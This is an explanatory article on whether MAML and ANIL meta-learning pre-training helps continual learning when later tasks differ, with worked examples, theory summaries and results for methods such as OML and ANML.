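# Does meta-learning pre-training with MAML or ANIL transfer to continual learning when the later tasks differ?

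## Few-shot tasks, MAML, ANIL and continual learning

Meta-learning trains a neural network on many small learning problems so that it can then learn a new one from a few examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, one of the best-known methods of this kind. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) simplified MAML into ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which needs less computation. Continual learning, an older field, studies networks that learn one problem after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how much MAML and ANIL help with continual learning, especially when the later problems are unlike the ones used in training.

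*Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns in a factory and then works in people's homes. In the factory, engineers can show it thousands of labelled objects, in any order and as often as they like. In a home, it might encounter a kettle with an unfamiliar shape, and the owner will label a few examples at most. The household decides the order of tasks, and earlier tasks may return. Some tasks are similar to those in the factory, such as telling new mugs apart. Others are different in kind. For example, the robot may have learned to sort laundry by fabric, while the family wants it sorted by owner, so the same shirts now need different labels. The robot has to learn quickly, keep what it has learned, and handle tasks it wasn't prepared for, but MAML and ANIL directly address only the need to learn quickly.

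### Few-shot tasks

In this literature, a task is a small learning problem with its own data and labels. In an N-way K-shot task, the network must tell N classes apart after receiving K labelled examples of each. Those N × K examples are called the support set. The network is then tested on further examples of the same classes, called the query set.

Researchers usually build such tasks from an ordinary labelled dataset. Omniglot, a common choice, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Finn and colleagues used 1,200 characters for training and kept the rest for testing. To make a 5-way 1-shot task, a program picks five characters at random, numbers them from 1 to 5, puts one drawing of each into the support set and takes the query set from the other drawings of those characters. A character labelled 2 in one task may be labelled 5 in the next, so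 the network cannot succeed by memorising each character's label.

The other standard dataset, miniImageNet, contains photographs from 64 classes for training, 12 for tuning and 24 for testing. Even a modest dataset like this yields a very large number of tasks, because there are about 7.6 million ways to choose five classes from 64.

The test tasks contain classes that were not in the training tasks, but they are drawn from the same dataset by the same procedure. Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* that this assumes training and test tasks are independent draws from one distribution over tasks, usually written p(T). After training on Omniglot, recognising new Omniglot characters fits this assumption, but sorting laundry by owner may not.

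### MAML

MAML trains the starting weights, θ, from which a network learns each new task, and does not change the network's architecture. It trains θ with two nested loops.

The inner loop learns one task. For task i, with support set Sᵢ, the program computes the loss L of the starting weights on the support set and takes a gradient step of size α:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

The result, θ′ᵢ, is a set of weights fitted to task i. In practice the inner loop often takes several such steps.

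The outer loop improves the starting weights. The program takes a batch of tasks, runs the inner loop separately on each, and measures how well each set of fitted weights does on that task's query set Qᵢ. It then looks for the θ that makes the total as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

by taking a step of size β on the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

MAML's outer loop computes the loss with the fitted weights θ′ᵢ but updates the starting weights θ. It therefore trains θ to perform well on a task after one or two gradient steps on a small support set, even if θ performs badly before those steps.

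In a toy experiment by Finn and colleagues, each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network had to recover the wave from 5, 10 or 20 points. Ordinary pre-training on all the waves at once gave the network conflicting targets, because the same input has a different right answer in every task, and the resulting network could not adapt to a new wave from so few points. Starting from MAML's weights, the network recovered the wave quickly, even when all the support points lay in one half of the input range. More gradient steps kept improving the fit, although the outer loop had trained for performance after a single step. This comparison puts ordinary pre-training at a disadvantage, though. In image classification, every class can keep one fixed label throughout the dataset, so the targets don't conflict.

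The outer gradient is expensive to compute. The fitted weights θ′ depend on θ in two ways: θ is the point from which the inner step sets out, and it also determines the gradient that sets the step's direction. For one task and one inner step, the chain rule gives

∇θ L(θ′; Q) = (I − αH) ∇θ′ L(θ′; Q)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. This is what people mean when they say that MAML takes a gradient through a gradient. H has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 100,000 weights would have an H of ten billion entries. Software avoids building it and computes only its product with a vector, at the price of an extra backward pass through the network. With several inner steps there is one such factor per step, and the program must hold the whole chain of computation in memory. Son, Lee and Kim (2023), in *When Meta-Learning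 Meets Online and Continual Learning*, list both costs among the reasons why critics doubt that the approach scales.

First-order MAML drops H. The outer loop computes the query gradient at the fitted weights θ′ and applies it to θ as if any change in θ changed θ′ by the same amount. Finn and colleagues were surprised to find that this barely changed accuracy on miniImageNet. First-order MAML reached 48.07% with one example per class and 63.15% with five, compared with 48.70% and 63.11% for the full method. Both differences are far smaller than the margins of error, and the network computation ran about a third faster. They suggested that part of the reason may be that networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero) are almost linear over short distances, which would leave the second derivatives near zero.

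*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) extended the idea with Reptile, which trains on a task for several steps and then moves the starting weights slightly towards the trained weights. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that first-order MAML introduces an irreducible bias into the outer gradient. This bias could still do harm elsewhere, even though accuracy was nearly equal on two benchmarks.

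### ANIL

ANIL changes one thing. Its inner loop updates only the output layer, the last layer of the network, which turns features into an answer. The layers below, which turn an image into features and which go by the name of the body, stay put while the network learns a task. The outer loop still trains everything, body included. If w stands for the weights of the output layer and b for those of the body, the inner step is

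w′ᵢ = w − α ∇w L(b, w; Sᵢ), with b unchanged

and the same restriction holds in training and in testing. Raghu and colleagues arrived at this design after finding that MAML's inner loop barely altered the body anyway. The output layer cannot be spared in the same way, because the labels are arbitrary. The first output unit may have to stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, and some part of the network must learn the new pairing.

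They illustrate the difference with a network of two weights. It predicts θ₂θ₁x for an input x, where θ₁ is the body and θ₂ is the output layer. Suppose both weights start at 1, the loss is half the squared error, α is 0.1, and the support set holds one example, x = 1 with the right answer 3. The network predicts 1, and the gradient for each weight is −2. MAML moves both weights to 1.2, while ANIL moves only θ₂ to 1.2. For a query input of 2, whose right answer is 6, MAML's fitted network predicts 2.88 and ANIL's predicts 2.4.

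The example also shows that ANIL is not a first-order method. In its outer loop, θ₁ affects the query prediction directly, as a factor in the product, and indirectly, because the update to θ₂ depended on θ₁. The full slope of the prediction with respect to θ₁ is 2 × (1.2 + 0.1) = 2.6. A first-order method would ignore the indirect part and use 2.4. ANIL includes the indirect part, but only for the output layer, so it takes less compute than MAML. Raghu and colleagues found that ANIL trained about 1.7 times as fast as MAML, level with first-order MAML, and learned new tasks at test time about four times as fast as MAML.

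The accuracies, in per cent, were close:

| Test on single new tasks | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.1 | 61.5 |

Raghu and colleagues describe MAML and ANIL as matching in performance. That is a fair summary, although ANIL scores 1.6 points lower than MAML on miniImageNet with five examples per class, a gap larger than the spread between their three training runs. The networks were also tiny, with four convolutional blocks of 32 or 64 filters each.

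All of these figures, like those for first-order MAML, measure performance on single new tasks. For each task, the program loads the starting weights, learns the task, scores the result and discards the fitted weights. Because no fitted weights carry over to the next task, this procedure cannot measure forgetting.

### Continual learning and how to score it

In continual learning, a model trains on a stream of tasks or examples whose distribution changes along the way. Split-MNIST, a simple benchmark, divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents them in turn. A network trained on these tasks by plain gradient descent loses accuracy on the earlier digits as it learns the later ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. Preventing forgetting is in tension with plasticity, the model's ability to keep learning new tasks, because weights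 that change freely enough to learn new tasks easily also lose old ones easily. Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, name two goals for the field: using existing knowledge to learn faster and keeping new updates from overwriting old knowledge.

Streams also differ in the information they give the model. Some provide all the data for the current task at once, while others provide one example at a time. Some also mark when one task ends and the next begins, but the robot in the home gets no such signal.

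There are several ways to score a model on a stream. The most common, final accuracy, waits until the stream is over and then tests the finished model on every task it has met:

final accuracy = average over tasks j of the accuracy of the last model on task j

Cumulative accuracy is instead the share of correct predictions across the whole stream. The model makes each prediction before it receives the right answer and learns from it. A separate forgetting score measures how much a task's accuracy drops between when the model finishes learning it and the end of the stream. Son and colleagues warn against reading the forgetting score alone, because a model whose accuracy on a task is zero throughout also scores zero forgetting.

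Final and cumulative accuracy can put the same two methods in opposite order. Suppose a robot meets tasks A, B and C, one after the other, and makes 100 predictions on each. A fast learner adapts almost at once but overwrites what it knew. A slow learner never does better than 60%, and never loses anything either. The figures below are invented, in per cent:

| | During A | During B | During C | Cumulative accuracy | A at the end | B at the end | C at the end | Final accuracy |
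|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 20 | 40 | 85 | 48 |
| Slow learner | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The fast learner leads by 25 points in cumulative accuracy but trails by 12 in final accuracy. If task A returns for another 100 predictions and the fast learner needs five of them to recover, scoring 20% on those five and 85% on the rest, it averages about 82% on the second visit. Forgetting lowers cumulative accuracy only through the errors made while relearning. When tasks change every few predictions, those errors affect a larger share of predictions, and the fast learner's lead shrinks.

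Neither measure is right for every application. Cumulative accuracy suits a household robot, where what matters is how often it gets things wrong during the week. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* argues for cumulative accuracy, but also gives the counterexample of a diagnostic system that could forget how to diagnose an earlier population of patients while learning about a new one. Even if the system recovered quickly, it could misdiagnose the first patients it saw from the earlier population.

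### Three ways to use meta-learned weights on a stream

MAML and ANIL produce starting weights, but they don't specify whether or how to update those weights once continual learning begins. Experiments that seem to disagree often differ in this respect.

The simplest choice is to restart from the same weights, θ, for every task. As in MAML's usual test procedure, the program loads θ, takes a few inner steps on the support set, makes its predictions and discards the fitted weights. The starting weights cannot deteriorate because they never change, but the program also retains nothing from the tasks it meets, so the robot needs as many labelled examples the hundredth time it handles the same laundry as it did the first time. If task boundaries are not marked, the program starts from θ, fits the latest batch of data and assumes the next batch belongs to the same task, so it tends to fail just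 after each switch and recover one batch later. Final accuracy is an awkward measure here because there is no single final model to test, and testing an old task requires its support set again.

Javed and White instead freeze the body after pre-training and let the top of the network learn the entire stream without restarting. Their method, OML (online-aware meta-learning), also changes the pre-training. Each practice episode is a sequence of examples, and the inner loop makes one update per example, in order. The outer loop then measures the loss on data from the whole sequence. If learning the fifteenth character makes the network worse at classifying the third, that loss rises, and the outer loop adjusts the body to reduce it. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a general recipe of this sort, in which the support set holds one new task and the query set holds examples from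 all tasks so far. Such training is usually called meta-continual learning.

In the Omniglot version of OML, the body has six layers, and the two layers above it keep learning, rather than the output layer alone. A full stream has 200 new characters with five images of each, and the network sees these 1,000 images only once. Javed and White report that freezing the body was essential, and that plain MAML did poorly online even when they trained it on sequences. Son and colleagues suggest this is because MAML lets every update change every weight, which can leave the network too plastic to retain what it learns.

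OML and ANIL both keep the body fixed after deployment. But ANIL is meta-trained on isolated tasks, and in its standard form its output layer is reset for each one. OML is meta-trained on sequences, and its top layers keep their updates until the end of the stream. Despite these differences, *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* uses ANIL to represent meta-continual learning in its experiments because both have static features. Results for ANIL can show how much a fixed body hurts performance, but they provide little evidence about the benefit of meta-training on sequences.

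The remaining option is to keep training the starting weights during the stream. Continual-MAML, the method proposed in the same 2020 paper, starts with ordinary MAML pre-training, then keeps two sets of weights, the starting weights θ and the weights θ′, which are fitted to the current task and make the predictions. When θ′ does much worse on a new batch than weights freshly fitted from θ, the method treats this as a change of task. It then uses stored data from the task that just ended to make an outer-loop update to θ, and fits a new θ′ from the result. The size of the update depends on the loss, so θ barely changes after familiar tasks and changes more after unfamiliar ones.

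Son and colleagues distinguish these designs by whether the sequence is in the inner or outer loop. In meta-continual learning, the inner loop processes a stream of examples within each practice episode. In what they call online or continual meta-learning, the outer loop processes a stream of tasks that keeps changing the starting weights. The names use similar words, and by their account even experienced researchers have trouble telling such frameworks apart.

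If the starting weights θ continue to be updated after pre-training, the robot can learn tasks that pre-training didn't cover, including ones that need features the network's body lacked. But these updates can also cause forgetting. The robot may lose the ability to learn an old type of task quickly, which is harder to notice than losing the answers to an old task. Every later task starts from the same θ, so updating it on a month of laundry could make the robot slower to learn tasks with mugs.

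## What MAML and ANIL assume about later tasks

MAML and ANIL both train for good average performance on one distribution of tasks, p(T). Their behaviour on tasks from another distribution depends on what that distribution has in common with p(T), so whether the starting weights need to change after deployment depends on how closely the later tasks resemble those in pre-training.

### An average over one distribution

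Over many batches, the outer loop amounts to solving

minimise over θ: average over tasks T from p(T) of L(θ′_T; Q_T)

where θ′_T stands for the weights fitted to task T. Each task counts in proportion to how often p(T) produces it. If one pre-training task in a thousand asks the robot to sort laundry by owner, then raising the loss on such tasks by 1 adds only 0.001 to the average. If no pre-training task does, sorting by owner does not enter the average at all. Two sets of starting weights can then score equally well in pre-training, although one of them learns to sort by owner in a few steps and the other cannot. Unfamiliar tasks may still go well, because tasks often share useful features, but nothing in the objective enforces it.

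The objective also assumes a fixed number of inner steps and a fixed support set size. It does not depend on the order of the tasks or on accuracy on earlier ones.

Researchers disagree about when test tasks fall outside p(T). Many treat tasks built from new miniImageNet classes as coming from the same distribution, because the classes were split at random. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) argues that this is a mistake, because the tasks have to be sampled at random, not the classes. If the tasks came from a small pool of classes, the training and test tasks would share some classes. If they came from a very large pool, thousands of training tasks would cover far more than 64 classes. miniImageNet's training tasks use only 64 classes and share none with the test tasks, so the two sets of tasks must have different distributions.

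The distinction affected which methods performed best in their tests on single new tasks. Of four meta-learning methods, the one that ranked first on new miniImageNet classes ranked third on shoe-sorting tasks, where training and test tasks did share a distribution. First-order MAML ranked last on both. Their formal point is sound, but it groups unfamiliar Omniglot characters with laundry sorted by owner, which are very different problems for a network.

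### Five kinds of task shift

A task consists of inputs, a rule that labels them, a number of support examples and, in a stream, a position among other tasks. Each of these can change:

- New classes in the same domain: the robot meets mugs of unfamiliar shapes, after learning to tell other mugs apart by shape.
- New kinds of input: the robot handled tools in the factory and now handles food, or its new camera gives darker images.
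- A new labelling rule on the same inputs: the family sorts the same shirts by owner instead of by fabric. Merely renumbering the classes does not count, because few-shot pre-training already numbers them arbitrarily.
- A different number of examples: pre-training used five labelled images per class, and the owner provides one.
- A different order or rate of task changes: each task could have come from pre-training, but the robot sees nothing but laundry for a month, or changes task every few minutes.

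Several of these may well occur at once in a home. Tests on single new tasks can show the effects of the first four, but measuring the effects of order and rate requires a stream of tasks.

### When the best starting point moves

A model with a single weight is enough to show what a shift costs. Suppose each task has a target c and a loss of ½(θ − c)², and that in pre-training c has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The gradient is θ − c, so an inner step of size 0.4 gives

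θ′ = θ − 0.4(θ − c), and therefore θ′ − c = 0.6(θ − c)

The loss after the step is ½ × 0.36 × (θ − c)², or 0.18(θ − c)². For tasks whose targets have mean m and variance 1, the expected loss is

0.18 × [1 + (θ − m)²]

MAML therefore learns θ = 0, which gives an expected loss of 0.18 on tasks like those in pre-training. If the mean of c then moves to 3, the expected loss rises to 0.18 × 10 = 1.8.

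The inner step still removes 64% of the loss, but learning now starts too far from the solution, so the step takes the loss from 5 to 1.8 instead of from 0.5 to 0.18. Two more steps would bring it down to 0.23, so here the shift slows learning but doesn't hurt final performance. That is partly because each gradient in this example determines c exactly. With a few noisy examples, extra steps would also fit the noise.

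Now suppose that half the tasks in a stream are old and half have moved, and that the program restarts from the same θ for each one:

| Starting weight | Loss on old tasks | Loss on moved tasks | Average over the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

The best compromise is a single starting weight of 1.5, which still gives more than three times the original loss of 0.18. Reaching 0.18 on every task would require either two starting weights and a way to choose between them, or one starting weight that changes when the tasks change.

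This is not specific to MAML, because ordinary pre-training, which would minimise the average of ½(θ − c)² with no inner step, also arrives at θ = 0. The example measures what any fixed starting point loses when the tasks shift, but it does not show which kind of pre-training finds a better starting point.

### When the body lacks a feature

More inner steps cannot repair every shift. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and ANIL's body passes on only x₁ because no pre-training task needed x₂. A new task has the target 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The output layer can only multiply x₁ by some weight w, so the expected squared error is

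(0.6 − w)² + 0.64

Even the best choice, w = 0.6, leaves an error of 0.64. More examples help the robot find that w, but they can't bring the error below 0.64. The target has a variance of 1, so the model leaves 64% of that variance unexplained.

MAML can also change the body. Suppose the body outputs b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 at the start, and the output weight is already 0.6. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to b₂ is −0.8 × 0.6 = −0.48, so a step of size 0.1 raises b₂ to 0.048. The network now predicts 0.6x₁ + 0.029x₂, and the squared error falls only from 0.64 to about 0.59. Halving the error would take about ten steps of this size if the output weight stayed at 0.6. If the output weight had started at 0, the first step would not have changed b₂, because the gradient that reaches the body is proportional to the output weight. The body has to change here,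 but MAML's usual handful of inner steps changes it only slightly.

Meta-learning can produce a body that ignores x₂. In *First-order ANIL provably learns representations despite overparametrization*, Yüksel, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) studied linear networks wide enough to pass on more than the tasks need. They proved that first-order ANIL, in the limit of infinitely many pre-training tasks, drives the body's response to every unused direction to zero. With few support examples, the output layer can fit noise through an unused direction, which raises the loss on the query set, so the outer loop suppresses that direction.

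This suppression helps on familiar tasks. In a simulation with 50 inputs, where the tasks used only five directions, first-order ANIL had an excess error of 0.81 after one gradient step on 20 examples. The error was 1.84 for regression without pre-training and 1.78 for an idealised version of ANIL with unlimited support examples in pre-training, which does not suppress the unused directions. But the same suppression removes information that is necessary for the x₂ task. The process is slow, though, and a few unused directions in the simulation faded very slowly or not quite completely, so a real body might keep a faint trace of x₂ that the output layer could amplify.

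### A theorem about shared features

The positive side of the argument is that MAML and ANIL do find the features that their pre-training tasks share. Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, proved this for a two-layer linear network. Each task is a regression problem with d inputs, and the right answer is

y = ⟨B\*w\*, x⟩ + noise

The matrix B\* is the same for all tasks and picks out k directions among the d inputs, with k much smaller than d. The k numbers in w\* differ from task to task. In the previous example, d was 2, k was 1, and B\* picked out x₁. Learning a new task takes on the order of k examples if B\* is already known, and on the order of d if it isn't.

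The result for ANIL, in its simplest form, assumes unlimited examples per task and rests on these conditions:

- Shared structure: every task's rule uses only the k directions in B\*, and the network's body has exactly k units.
- Task variety: in every batch, the vectors w\* cover all k directions. Formally, the average of w\*w\*ᵀ over the batch has eigenvalues between μ² and L², with μ above zero.
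- Standardised inputs: the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and do not correlate with each other.
- A suitable start: the output weights begin at zero, the body B has a scale matched to the inner step size (αBᵀB = I), both step sizes are small enough, and the body is not too far from B\*.

The measure of distance is the sine of the largest angle between the directions the body passes on and those in B\*. It is 0 when they coincide, and 1 when the body misses some needed direction entirely. If it begins at no more than √0.9, or about 0.95, then after T outer-loop steps

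distance ≤ (1 − ½αβE₀μ²)^(T−1), where E₀ = 0.9 − (initial distance)²

The distance shrinks exponentially, and faster when the tasks are more varied. If the tasks don't cover every direction, μ is zero and the expression in brackets equals 1, so the distance is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

The inner loop makes this work. If all tasks share one output layer w, each outer-loop step can bring the body closer to B\* in at most one direction, and in practice the direction of w changes little. An inner step gives each task its own output weights, so varied tasks move the body towards B\* in all k directions at once. In simulations by Collins and colleagues, training without the inner loop failed to find the shared directions, but that comparison forced all tasks to use one output layer, which is more restrictive than most ordinary pre-training. Yüksel and colleagues point out that standard multi-task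 methods, which give each task its own output weights, also recover the shared directions when the body has the right width. They prove that first-order ANIL has the advantage of recovering them even when the body is too wide.

MAML needs stronger conditions than ANIL because moving the body in the inner loop interferes with the process. No task's w\* can be much larger than the others, and the body must start closer to B\* than in ANIL, within a distance proportional to k^(−0.75)(L/μ)^(−1.5). With k = 16 shared directions and L/μ = 4, this distance is 1/64 times a constant. First-order MAML also needs the average of w\* to stay close to zero. In a simulation with little variety among the tasks, MAML converged quickly only from a good start, and first-order MAML did not converge quickly even from a good start.

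With limited data, ANIL needs roughly k³d/n + k³ examples per task, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of tasks per batch. This can be far fewer than d when k is small and n is large. These results all describe pre-training in a linear network, and none covers what happens to the output layer when one task follows another.

### Which conditions each shift breaks

| Kind of shift | Condition that fails |
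|---|---|
| New classes in the same domain | None, if the shared features also separate the new classes; otherwise shared structure |
| New kinds of input | Standardised inputs; also shared structure, if the new inputs need other features |
| A new labelling rule on the same inputs | Shared structure, unless the new rule uses the same features |
| A different number of examples | None in the version with unlimited examples; with limited data, the match between support sets before and after deployment |
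| A different order or rate of task changes | Task variety within each batch, if the starting weights keep learning |

Adaptation can fail on new inputs even when the features are right. In the theorem's setting, once the body matches B\*, one inner step from zero output weights solves a new task exactly. If every input then doubles in size, the gradient quadruples, and the same step produces output weights four times their correct values. This makes the prediction error three times what it was before the step. A smaller step size would fix this, but a labelling rule that depends on x₂ would require changing the body.

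A new task can also use the right features and still be harder than the pre-training tasks. Yüksel and colleagues bound the error on a new task within the shared directions after one gradient step. Two of the three terms in their bound grow in proportion to the length of w\*, so a task whose weights lie far from the pre-training average of zero comes with a weaker guarantee. This is the one-parameter example again, in more dimensions. (The scale of the learned features also depends on the number of support examples in pre-training.)

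The order of later tasks does no harm if the starting weights stay fixed and the program knows when to restart. Order matters if the outer loop keeps running during the stream, because the theorem requires variety in every batch. A month of laundry may involve only one or two of the k directions. If the outer loop updates after each task, a batch contains one w\* and cannot cover more than one direction. The guarantee for pre-training then does not apply to the stream, although such updates may still work.

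### When tasks share features only roughly

Real tasks are unlikely to share exactly the same features. In *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) assume instead that each task has its own ideal body, within a distance δ₀ of a common one. They compare a MAML-like procedure, which looks for a body close to a good one for every task, with one that fits a single frozen body for all tasks and separate output weights for each.

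They then construct a family of tasks on which freezing fails. The tasks share features that correspond to weak signals in the input, but each task also deviates in its own way along a few strong signals. A frozen body reduces prediction error most by passing on the strong signals, so it misses the shared features. In the worst case, the error on a new task with n examples is on the order of d/n even after unlimited pre-training, which is no better than with no pre-training. The MAML-like procedure reduces the error to the order of 1/√n when that is smaller. With d and n both at 10,000, the two rates are 1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

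This is a strong argument for letting the body adapt, but it applies to ANIL only by analogy. The frozen procedure finds the best output weights for each task, whereas ANIL takes a few gradient steps, and neither the frozen procedure nor the adapting one uses a separate query set, as ANIL does. The new tasks also belong to the same family as the pre-training tasks. For more general networks, Chua and colleagues have to assume that a body that suits the pre-training tasks will, on average, nearly suit the later ones. A large task shift could make that assumption false.

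### Bounds that depend on distance

Other work puts the distance between earlier and later tasks into the bound itself. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, do this for MAML with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For m pre-training tasks with data distributions pᵢ and average p̄, the loss on a new task after one inner step differs from the average pre-training loss by at most

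(4αG²/m) Σᵢ TV(p_new, pᵢ) + (M + 2αG²) TV(p_new, p̄)

where G limits the size of the gradient and M the size of the loss. More pre-training data reduces the other sources of error but leaves this difference in place. If someone knows roughly which tasks are coming, giving more weight to similar pre-training tasks tightens the bound.

In practice, the bound quickly becomes uninformative. Images of a new character almost never match images of the old ones, so every total variation in the formula is close to 1. The bound is then about M + 6αG², which is more than the largest loss the analysis allows. Yet MAML does well on new Omniglot characters. Total variation measures only whether the data overlap, not whether the same features are useful. The proof also requires strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and the losses of neural networks are not strongly convex.

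Bounds based on information theory do not require convexity but have a similar weakness. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable the same data are under two distributions. A bound in *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) has a term for how closely tasks are related, and this term remains however many tasks and examples there are. The most recent version, in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025), splits the gap between training and later loss into three parts. The first reflects how much the starting weights depend on the particular pre-training data, and the second reflects how much the fitted weights depend on their support sets. Extra pre-training data does not reduce the third part, √(2σ² × KL divergence), where σ describes how widely losses vary.

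The divergence depends on direction, and here it is infinite if pre-training includes data that later tasks never produce, even when pre-training also covered everything they do produce. For example, it would be infinite if pre-training included factory parts and the later tasks were in a home where those parts never turn up. Liu therefore derives a separate bound for training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it. Adding pre-training tasks that are unrelated to the later ones can loosen this bound. Suppose 10 out of 100 pre-training tasks are relevant, and the total grows to 1,000 with the same 10 relevant ones. The bound now adds up ten times as many terms, so it loosens unless the average term falls to a tenth of its former size or less. A looser bound does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, which has to be measured in experiments.

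Of these analyses, only *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) deals with streams. It studies starting weights that are updated as tasks arrive, and measures regret, the total loss while learning a task minus the total loss of the best fixed weights for that task. For convex losses and a long stream, the average regret per task is at most on the order of GV√m, where m is now the number of examples in a task and V is the typical distance from the best single starting point to each task's best weights. In the one-parameter example, V is 1 for the old tasks alone and about 1.8 for the mixture of old and moved tasks.

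If the best starting point changes over time, the bound can use distances from a moving point instead, but this loosens the bound by an amount that depends on how far the point moves. When old and moved tasks alternate in blocks of 100, the point moves 3 units per block, or 0.03 per task. When they alternate one by one, it moves 3 units per task, and following it is no longer worthwhile. The guarantee therefore depends directly on the order and rate of task changes. The analysis fits Reptile better than MAML, which departs further from the theory because it uses separate query data. Regret is also closer to cumulative accuracy than to final accuracy, so low regret does not rule out forgetting.

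## The view that meta-learned pre-training prepares a model for continual learning

MAML's objective contains no penalty for forgetting. Researchers who hold this view conclude that pre-training should add one, by training the model on sequences of tasks like those it will have to learn after deployment. In the factory, the robot would practise on thousands of short sequences of objects, as in OML, and it would enter the home with weights trained for learning in sequence.

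Most other remedies for forgetting use hand-designed rules, such as storing old examples or protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) argue for optimising directly for learning without forgetting. They expect learned remedies to replace hand-designed ones, as learned features did in image recognition once there was enough data and computing power. The weak point of this argument is that a learned remedy depends on the tasks used in meta-training. It may be a general way to learn tasks in sequence, or it may protect only the kind of knowledge that the model learned during meta-training.

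### How features affect forgetting

Rehearsal can reduce forgetting because the features partly determine how much one update disturbs another. Suppose the body turns examples A and B into feature vectors z_A and z_B, and a linear output layer makes the prediction. With half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step of size α on A changes the prediction for B by

α × (error on A) × ⟨z_A, z_B⟩

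If A and B have no active features in common, the product is zero and learning A does not affect B. If A and B are two drawings of the same character, a large overlap is useful because learning one helps with the other. Javed and White doubt that ordinary training would produce features that overlap in this way by chance, so they train for them.

OML produced features with little overlap, although its objective has no term for overlap. On average, an Omniglot image activated 3.8% of the features in OML's body, compared with 38% after ordinary pre-training. If the body's 2,304 output features were active independently of each other, two random images would share about three active features under OML and about 330 under ordinary pre-training. OML left no feature permanently unused, whereas a method that enforced similar sparsity directly left 14% unused.

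### OML

OML keeps the body fixed during each rehearsal, as it does in the stream, and only the outer loop changes it. A full rehearsal would require a gradient through 1,000 consecutive updates. To make the computation manageable on Omniglot, Javed and White cut the sequence into pieces of five updates. After each piece, they measured the loss on everything learned so far and added up the resulting gradients.

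They also built a control, MAML-Rep, to measure what the rehearsal contributes. It has the same frozen body and trainable top layers as OML, but it is trained on separate 5-way 5-shot tasks and learns from each support set as a batch, so it closely resembles ANIL. OML and MAML-Rep did equally well when the network could go through the new characters five times in shuffled order, so their features were about equally good for telling characters apart. OML did better when the characters arrived one after another.

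Another experiment compared OML with ordinary pre-training on streams of 50 new characters, with 15 images of each for learning and five for testing. The figures are final accuracy in per cent:

| How the network learned the stream | Ordinary pre-training, whole network learns | Ordinary pre-training, frozen body | OML, frozen body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character after another | 4.6 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
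| Same images in shuffled order | 54.0 | 54.3 | 75.1 |
| In sequence, while replaying 200 stored examples | 52.6 | 36.7 | 68.2 |

OML leads the frozen ordinary body by about 44 points when the characters arrive one after another, and by 21 points when the images are shuffled and forgetting is a much smaller problem. Slightly less than half of the advantage therefore comes from learning new characters better in a single pass, and the rest from forgetting less when they arrive in order. OML without stored examples also beats both ordinary versions with replay.

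### ANML

ANML, the method of Beaulieu and colleagues, keeps OML's outer objective but changes the network. It runs two networks on the same image. The prediction network computes features and an answer. The neuromodulatory network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the prediction network multiplies its features by these numbers before its last layer. A feature multiplied by 0 has no influence on the answer and receives no gradient, so the weights that produce it don't change. The neuromodulatory network therefore controls which parts of the prediction network are active for an image and which parts can learn from it.

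Each rehearsal goes as follows:

1. The program picks one pre-training character and resets the output weights for that character to random values, so that the network has to learn it again.
2. In the inner loop, the prediction network makes 20 updates, one for each image of the character. All its layers may change, while the neuromodulatory network stays fixed.
3. The outer loop measures the loss on those 20 images and on 64 images drawn at random from all the pre-training characters, called the remember set.
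4. The outer loop updates the starting weights of both networks to reduce that loss.

The loss on the remember set rises if learning one character damages knowledge of the others. But in each rehearsal, the model learns only one character before the test. Over a long stream, the damage from each character has to be tiny for the model to remember the early ones. If each new character removed 1% of the remaining accuracy on the first one, almost none would be left after 599 more. At 0.1% per character, 55% of the original accuracy would be left.

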